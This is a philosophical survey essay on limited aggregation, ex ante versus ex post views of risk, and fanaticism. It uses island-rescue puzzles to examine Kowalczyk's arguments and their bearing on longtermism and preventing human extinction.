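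An ex post view of moral options allows you to redirect the ship because doing so would be permissible in each state, but neither of you could accept that choice for your own sake. An ex ante view is based on each person's prospect and forbids this choice, which seems better. But suppose the radio won't work until the fog has cleared. Once you know where you are, the ex ante view lets you redirect the ship in either situation. It therefore lets you plan to redirect the ship whatever you learn, even though this plan is worse for both of you from the start.

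Resolute choosers can avoid this, but only by giving up some of the freedom they wanted to defend. They must either forbid you to save your own leg when you are on the farther island or forbid you to be generous when you are on the closer one. If we instead judge each choice separately, the ex ante view has an even stranger result, since it can require you to make someone wait merely to stop yourself from making a better-informed choice. Suppose that playing music now will drain the radio's battery and cause a minor delay, after which the ship will reach the closer island. If you save the battery, you will later be equally likely to redirect the ship or leave it alone, since both will be permissible. When the longer delay is bad enough, both of you have better prospects if you play the music, so you must play it.

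The philosopher Daniel Muñoz imagines a pill that would cure both your headache and somebody else's, and thinks you may decline to take it. Declining would violate ex ante Pareto even without uncertainty, so one might doubt that the principle applies to our own interests at all. Kowalczyk and Penn reply that we could make an exception for such cases, and that it is much less plausible that you may take a pill that causes migraines when it is convenient not to. They claim that anyone who accepts that choices must be justifiable to each person will probably have to accept a morality more demanding than common-sense morality, but they don't argue for that ideal itself.

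### Three islands in the fog

In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) considers a captain with medicine that three islands need. Without it, the only person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, many smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. Suppose that a lost arm is close enough to death, and a lost finger is close enough to a lost arm but not to death. The captain should then save B rather than A, C rather than B, and A rather than C.

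Because of fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three equally likely positions. From each, it can reach the nearer of two islands immediately or the farther one after a stressful delay.

| Option and people affected | A close, B remote | B close, C remote | C close, A remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer island: A (1 person) | Saved | Dies | Dies |
| Closer island: B (1,000) | Lose an arm | Saved | Lose an arm |
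| Closer island: C (1,000,000) | Lose a finger | Lose a finger | Saved |
| More remote island: A (1 person) | Dies | Dies | Saved after delay |
| More remote island: B (1,000) | Saved after delay | Lose an arm | Lose an arm |
| More remote island: C (1,000,000) | Lose a finger | Saved after delay | Lose a finger |

In each column, limited aggregation favours the more remote island. Statewise dominance requires us to choose what we would choose in every state, so it requires the captain to head there. In each row, the islander has a 1/3 chance of rescue under either option, and the options differ only in the delay, so everyone would vote for the closer island. Believers in limited aggregation must therefore reject ex ante Pareto, statewise dominance, or what Kowalczyk calls the better-prize principle, on which a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one.

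Older puzzles need the further assumption that people aren't extremely averse to risk. In a typical one, *n* shipwrecked passengers are on two islands, and nobody knows who is where. One passenger, alone on an island, will die of dehydration, and the rest will get migraines. Water for the lone passenger would turn the death into a migraine, while water for the others would prevent their migraines. Under the first option, everyone is certain to get a migraine. Under the second, everyone has a 1/*n* chance of death and otherwise perfect health. Most of us would take that chance if *n* were large enough, but an extremely cautious person might prefer the migraine. In the three-island case, even someone infinitely averse to risk prefers the closer island, because swapping a late rescue for an equally likely prompt one can't make the worst possible result worse.

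Kowalczyk expects some readers to give up limited aggregation and others to choose between two versions of it. On the ex ante version, we work out each person's expected loss under an option compared with the alternative, then add up the expected losses that are large enough to be relevant. On the ex post version, we decide which harms are relevant within each state, add them up, and then take the probability-weighted average across states.

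Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as 100, a lost arm as 10, a lost finger as 1 and the delay as 0.1. On the ex ante version, heading for the more remote island costs every islander a third of 0.1 in expectation, and heading for the closer one costs nobody anything. The ex post version gives the opposite answer:

| State | Relevant harm from choosing the closer island | Relevant harm from choosing the more remote island |
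|---|---|---|
| A close, B remote | 1,000 × 9.9 = 9,900 | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| B close, C remote | 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 900,000 | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 |
| C close, A remote | 1 × 99.9 = 99.9 | 0, since lost fingers are not relevant here |
| Average | About 303,333 | About 3,367 |

Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach to risk within contractualism, the theory that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, criticises his view and defends an ex post alternative that compares the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. Kowalczyk suspects that hybrid views may have the problems of both approaches and lack a unified rationale.

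### Whose prospect is it?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani has raised an objection that affects all three papers. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. She knows that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival produces 10 units of welfare for that patient and none for the other, while splitting it produces 4 for each. Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5 under the first policy, so it seems better for both. But Alice and Belinda are the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and the first policy is worse for Ms Jones, who gets 0 instead of 4.

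If a policy only has to be better for everyone under at least one way of picking people out, ex ante Pareto turns into a form of utilitarianism in almost all realistic cases. Mahtani prefers a much weaker principle, on which the policy has to be better under every way, but this version has surprising gaps. Suppose Martha can have either 4 units for certain or a gamble that gives her 9 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while Neil has 15 either way. The gamble has a higher expected value for Martha and doesn't affect Neil. But someone we pick out as "Neil if the coin lands heads, Martha if it lands tails" has a worse prospect with the gamble, so the principle doesn't favour it.

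The same argument applies to Kowalczyk's cases. "The person on the footbridge" is certain to die if you push the lever and certain to live if you don't. Redirecting the ship with the single dose is better for "the person on the farther island", and sending the medicine to the more remote island is better for "the first person in the alphabet on that island". On Mahtani's preferred reading, ex ante Pareto therefore does not rank the options in any of these cases. On the other reading it does, but it then amounts to utilitarianism, and people who believe in constraints, moral options or limited aggregation don't have to accept it.

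I think the best reply appeals to what the people themselves would ask for. Kowalczyk notes that rational and self-interested islanders would unanimously vote for a captain who headed for the closer island. Each would be voting for "me", whatever names the captain used. This gives us a reason to prefer some ways of picking people out, though Mahtani holds that any such preference is itself a moral choice. The reply is also less decisive in the suitcase case, because the person on the footbridge would change their vote if they learned where they were.

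Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, places Kowalczyk's 2022 paper among many results that go back to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a way of adding up individual utilities from principles about risk. He argues that the mistake is to assume that the value of an outcome depends only on people's welfare, and that we can keep ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance if we deny this. Whether the two people like taking risks might also affect whether 10 for one and 0 for the other is better than 5 each. This helps little with the three islands, where everyone prefers the closer one whatever their attitude to risk.

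### Tiny benefits for vast numbers of people

Limits on aggregation offer a way to resist longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reasons to focus on people who will live thousands of years from now or later. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that we can usually improve each of these people's prospects only slightly, so the case for helping them depends on adding up slight improvements across a vast population. She imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund research into AI security. There is a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and the research would lower it to one in two million, saving 50 lives in expectation.

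On an ex ante view, each of the 100 million has a claim only to a very slightly lower risk of death. Curran argues that such claims are not relevant to a patient's near-certain death. It would be wrong, for example, to let a child choke because crossing the road to help carried a tiny risk of a fatal accident. Her ex post view gives the same result. The catastrophe would kill everyone or nobody, so she discounts each possible death by its improbability and finds the discounted claim too weak to compete with a patient's.

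She credits Kowalczyk with the objection that we could do this in the other order. We would first judge whether 100 million deaths are relevant to ten, which they clearly are, and discounting them afterwards would leave 50 expected deaths against ten. Curran replies that this order would make us far too cautious. We could never allow a convenient new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because of the tiny chance that a plane would fall on them. But this doesn't seem to follow on Kowalczyk's ex post version, which compares harms within each state. In nearly every state no plane falls, so there is no death to make the travellers' convenience irrelevant, and the flight path can go ahead. Kowalczyk notes, though, that judging relevance state by state may cause other problems.

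The paper does not discuss the far future, so what its three-island puzzle implies for this debate is an inference. Someone who wants to use limited aggregation against longtermism can adopt the ex ante version, but must reject statewise dominance. The ex post version violates ex ante Pareto, a principle Curran herself calls extremely plausible, and it can favour the research after all if we judge relevance within each state. These problems make this objection to longtermism less attractive, but they don't refute it, because a believer in limited aggregation may decide that one of the principles is worth giving up.

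Another option is to refuse to aggregate at all. Someone who always prevents the greatest individual harm would save the closer island in the first two states and the more remote one in the third, so statewise dominance would not settle the choice and the new puzzle would not arise. They would still face the shipwreck puzzle, and would have to let any number of people lose an arm rather than let one person die. They would also have even less reason to prioritize tiny benefits for future people. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism, which in its best-known form does not aggregate, is largely incompatible with longtermism.

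## Tiny chances of saving many people, and human extinction (2024 onwards)

Longtermists usually want to prevent human extinction. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) explores an argument that they should hasten it instead. Any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely, and someone very averse to risk might give up the happy future to avoid the miserable one. Pettigrew thinks our choices should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone they affect, giving more weight to people who are more cautious.

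Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make three replies. First, we have little reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. Second, deferring to future people is unworkable, because our choices affect who will exist and so which attitudes they will have. In their example, someone can have a child earlier or later. The earlier child would be cautious but face an uncertain life, and the later one would be bold but have a secure life, so by either child's attitude to risk, it would be better to have the other. Third, even very cautious people should work directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism, since the realistic ways of ending humanity, such as war, would also make a miserable future more likely.

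One might defer to people's attitudes to risk because they reflect people's interests. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh test this idea with two policies:

| Probability | First policy: Ann | First policy: Bob | Second policy: Ann | Second policy: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

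Ann prefers a certain small benefit to a gamble that could leave her with nothing. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers a 1% chance of a large benefit to a 2% chance of a small one. If these preferences reflect their interests, ex ante Pareto implies that the first policy is better. But in each row the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who receives them, so an impartial policy-maker should be indifferent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that such preferences probably don't reflect people's interests.

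Mogensen (2022) makes a similar criticism in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Pettigrew applies one cautious attitude to total welfare, which can mean choosing a gamble that everyone affected would refuse. Respecting each person's attitude separately would avoid this, but it requires knowing how good a prospect is for someone who may never exist, and Mogensen doubts that there is an answer.

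### One person for certain, or four with a chance of one in three

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends fanaticism for rescue scenarios, in which each affected person either lives or dies, with life equally good and death equally bad for all. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain finite good and any chance above zero, however small, that chance of some large enough finite good is better than the certain good.

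In Risky Rescue, a volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat has time to head for only one. The captain is certain to reach the small island, where A lives alone. B, C, D and E live on the large island, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea around it is calm enough to cross. Kowalczyk keeps the numbers small so that choosing the large island won't seem fanatical.

| | Head for the small island | Head for the large island |
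|---|---|---|
| People saved if the sea is calm (1/3) | 1 | 4 |
| People saved if the sea is stormy (2/3) | 1 | 0 |
| A's chance of survival | 1 | 0 |
| Chance for each of B, C, D and E | 0 | 1/3 |
| Chance for each person in the opaque version | 1/5 = 3/15 | 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 |

A has a better prospect if the captain heads for the small island, and the others have a better one if the captain heads for the large island, so ex ante Pareto doesn't settle the case. Kowalczyk therefore turns to an opaque version, in which the captain has lost the address book but still has the list of inhabitants, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading there gives everyone a 3/15 chance of survival. Heading for the large island saves a given person only if they live there and the sea is calm, which gives everyone a 4/15 chance. Kowalczyk infers that the large island is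 the better choice from what he calls the greater-chance principle, that in a rescue scenario it is better if every affected person has a greater chance of survival. This principle is close to ex ante Pareto, but it concerns what is better rather than what one should choose.

He needs three more premises to extend this conclusion to the original case. By impartiality, saving any four people in the opaque version is exactly as good as saving B, C, D and E, and saving any one person is exactly as good as saving A. Each choice therefore has equally good outcomes in the two cases in every state. By statewise indifference, heading for the large island is then exactly as good in the original case as in the opaque version, and so is heading for the small one. By transitivity, heading for the large island is also the better choice in the original case.

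The same reasoning works for any numbers. Suppose there are *n* people on the small island and *m* on the large one, and the captain has a probability *p* of reaching the large one. In the opaque version, each person's chance of survival is *n*/(*n* + *m*) if the captain heads for the small island and *pm*/(*n* + *m*) if the captain heads for the large one. The large island is therefore better whenever *pm* is greater than *n*, that is, whenever heading there would save more people on average. With ten people on the small island and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the large one, the large island would need more than ten million people.

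A utilitarian would agree, but Kowalczyk's premises are weaker than those of most arguments for utilitarianism. For example, he doesn't assume that it is best for each person to maximise their own expected welfare.

### Ignoring small probabilities, and being cautious

Some philosophers think we may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Suppose ten people live on the small island and 20 million on the large one, which the captain has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching. In the opaque version, everyone has about a one-in-two-million chance of survival if the captain heads for the small island, and about one in a million if the captain heads for the large one. Each person is comparing two chances of survival, rather than a tiny chance of a great good with the certainty of a lesser one, so even people who discount tiny probabilities can agree that the greater chance is better.

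The argument conflicts with ignoring small probabilities when we judge what is best overall. A captain who ignored them would head for the small island even in the opaque version, halving everyone's chance of survival. Kowalczyk finds it implausible that we could ignore a possibility in judging what is best overall when no individual could plausibly ignore it.

The captain may also have too little evidence to settle on one probability. On a popular view, one option is better than another only if it is better on every probability that the evidence allows. If those probabilities range from one in a million to one in a thousand, we can apply the argument to one in a million and find a population large enough for the whole range. But if the range includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, no population is large enough, and the long shot is at best no worse than the certain rescue.

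Kowalczyk's premises are even compatible with giving absolute priority to the worst off. On what he calls the ex-post lexical view, we first compare the worst level of welfare anyone might have under each option. If those levels are equal, we prefer the option with fewer people expected to be at that level, and if that is also a tie, we compare the next-worst level. This is extremely cautious when only one person is affected, since we would give up any amount of expected welfare for a slightly better worst case. In Risky Rescue, however, the worst result is death whichever island the captain chooses, so we compare expected deaths. Four people die if the captain heads for the small island. If he heads for the large one, one person dies if the sea is calm and five die if it is stormy, an average of about 3.67. The long shot is therefore better on this view too, although benefits to better-off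 people can never outweigh a loss to someone worse off.

Caution about the total number of survivors is harder to combine with the argument. Suppose the captain gives extra weight to worse totals by squaring the probability of reaching the large island, a version of the kind of rule Pettigrew uses. The large island then scores 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.44, while the small one scores 1. The captain would choose the small island even in the opaque version, where all five people have a better chance with the large one, so it is hard to say for whose sake the captain would be so cautious.

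But this captain is still a fanatic. With ten people on the large island, the long shot's score rises to about 1.11, so the captain chooses it. Wilkinson points out in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that many rules of this kind have fanatical implications if there is no limit to the value of saving more lives.

A critic could avoid fanaticism altogether by saying that there is such a limit, or that it matters most that at least somebody survives. Heading for the large island brings a 2/3 chance that everyone dies, but the greater-chance principle makes this irrelevant because it applies to each person's chance separately. I think this principle is the premise most open to doubt, although rejecting it means sometimes choosing an option that gives everyone a worse chance of living.

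Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that always rejecting long shots also has serious drawbacks, since it requires us to prefer some options in a circle, to violate a minimal dominance principle, or to deny that any outcome could be better or worse. He favours a middle position, on which we may have no preference between a long shot and a sure thing. Kowalczyk's premises don't allow this when *pm* is greater than *n*, because they imply that the long shot is better. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends rejecting fanaticism and argues that fanatics also face the more general difficulties.

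### Why long shots still make people uneasy

Kowalczyk expects many of us to remain uneasy, and he thinks this can be reasonable even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. You could instead save one life for certain. If the expert's estimate could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the donation could save anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives on average, so you should be quite unsure that it is better than the certain rescue. Unease about a particular long shot may reflect this uncertainty, so it isn't strong evidence against fanaticism in general.

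This explanation works best when the two options are close. If the donation might save ten times as many people, the same margin gives between 2.5 and 22.5 lives, which is always more than one, yet most people would probably feel just as uneasy. Doubt about the estimate also doesn't by itself favour the certain rescue. If errors in each direction are equally likely, the average is still 1.25 lives. A stronger argument from the margin of error would be that it extends to zero, in which case no number of lives could make us sure that the long shot was better.

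### Infinitely many people in danger

Kowalczyk himself presents a more serious problem. In Infinite Risky Rescue, an endless row of people is in danger, and there are two ways to help. The first has a 1/3 chance of saving only the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second has a 1/3 chance of saving only the second person, a 2/9 chance of saving the next two, a 4/27 chance of saving the next four, and so on.

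| Chance of survival | First way of helping | Second way of helping |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 |
| Second person | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Each of the next two | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Each of the next four | 8/27 | 4/27 |
| … | … | … |

The first way is better for everyone and doubles the chance of everyone after the first person, so it is better by the greater-chance principle. Yet both ways save one person with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on, so they are equally good by impartiality and statewise indifference. Kowalczyk's premises therefore contradict each other, and he accepts that his argument cannot be sound as it stands. He adds that a similar puzzle arises even if the population is certain to be finite, as long as infinitely many possible people have some chance of existing, which seems hard to rule out for the far future.

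Other arguments for fanaticism have similar trouble. Wilkinson relies on the idea that a comparison of two options shouldn't depend on things that neither affects, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed that this idea conflicts with fanaticism and a basic dominance principle. Suppose a game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Playing only if a coin lands heads is as good as playing only if it lands tails. Now suppose you will also receive the game's payoff if the coin lands heads, whichever option you choose. Choosing heads then gives you an even chance of double the payoff or nothing. Choosing tails gives you the payoff however the coin lands, which is better because you get 2 in place of nothing and every other amount is equally likely. Tails is now better even though the extra payoff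 was the same for both options. Wilkinson maintains that the argument's premises can still be defended.

A natural response to Kowalczyk's puzzle is to restrict one of its premises, applying the greater-chance principle only when finitely many possible people might exist, or statewise indifference only when there are finitely many possible states. Russell worries that such restrictions may be a sign that "there is something wrong about the underlying ideas", since the principles' original appeal doesn't seem to depend on finite numbers.

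Kowalczyk replies that the word "better" may be indeterminate in infinite cases. He compares this with Galileo's puzzle about the square numbers. There seem to be fewer squares than whole numbers, because the squares are only some of the whole numbers. But we can pair each whole number with its square, which suggests there are equally many. Each test works for finite collections, and on one account there is no fact about which test we should give up for infinite ones.

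Similarly, we could compare options by adding up the differences they make to each person's expected welfare, or by averaging the differences they make to total welfare across states. These methods agree in finite cases, including on fanaticism, but differ in Infinite Risky Rescue. If both are equally good ways of making "better" precise, we needn't choose which premise to restrict, and fanaticism is true either way. Kowalczyk sympathises with the worry that this would make some disputes in ethics merely verbal, but replies that it doesn't affect questions about finitely many people.

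His reply shows how fanaticism could survive the contradiction, but it will not persuade someone who already doubts the greater-chance principle in finite cases, because they will think there is another good way of spelling out "better" on which fanaticism is false.

### From rescuing people to preventing extinction

Kowalczyk opens *Saving Fanaticism* with a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who does not necessarily endorse it. Since humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives. This comparison requires a future with about 10 quadrillion lives, since a one-in-100-million chance of saving that many is worth 100 million lives on average.

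But everyone in Risky Rescue already exists, while most of the people in Bostrom's example do not. A person-affecting theorist can accept all of Kowalczyk's premises and still count only the deaths that extinction would cause. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by one in 100 million would save 80 lives on average, far fewer than a million.

Ignoring future people can lead us to prefer a greater risk of extinction. Suppose the last 500 people on Earth live on the two islands, 100 on the small one and 400 on the large one, which the captain again has a 1/3 chance of reaching. If we count only the islanders, heading for the large island is better, because it saves about 133 people on average instead of 100. But it brings a 2/3 chance that humanity dies out, while heading for the small island leaves 100 survivors who could have descendants.

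To close the gap, we need a premise about adding lives. Kowalczyk's earlier claim that adding a neutral life leaves the world equally good would close much of it, though he doesn't connect his papers in this way. Suppose everyone in danger is a newborn who will otherwise die almost at once, after a life that is neutral for them. If that claim is right, and we set aside the effects on others, the world is just as good if a newborn dies as if that child had never existed. Creating a happy person is then worth as much as saving a newborn who will be equally happy. By statewise indifference and transitivity, a probability *p* of creating *m* such people is better than saving *n* newborns for certain whenever *pm* is greater than *n*.

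Comparing new lives with the lives of adults also requires an exchange rate. On Bostrom's figures, creating a happy person would need to be worth only slightly more than a hundredth as much as saving a life. Each new life making the world a little better wouldn't be enough, since the improvements might shrink and never add up to much. A person-affecting theorist will reject the comparison with newborns altogether because, unlike a newborn who dies, someone who never exists isn't deprived of a good life.

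Efforts to prevent extinction also usually differ from a single rescue because, as Tarsney points out, humanity may survive or die out whatever we do, and we can at most shift the odds slightly. Kowalczyk's reasoning seems to extend to this case. If the people on the large island already have some chance of surviving and the captain can raise it by *d*, the same calculation favours going there when *dm* is greater than *n*. Even people who reject Kowalczyk's premises may often have to agree in practice. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that in realistic circumstances, any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, though the principle leaves some freedom in extreme cases.

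A bigger difference is that preventing extinction could make things worse. If the captain fails to reach the large island, nobody there is worse off than if the boat had gone elsewhere, but preventing extinction might lead to the long miserable future that worries Pettigrew. Anyone who gives weight to tiny chances of vast happiness should presumably do the same for tiny chances of vast misery.

Even if we accept a premise about adding lives and assume that the future is good on balance, we could conclude only that the long shot is better. To show that we must take it, we would need a version of transitivity for what people ought to do, which Kowalczyk regards as more controversial. Someone who believes in moral options could agree that spending their savings on a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be better, and still think they may keep the money.
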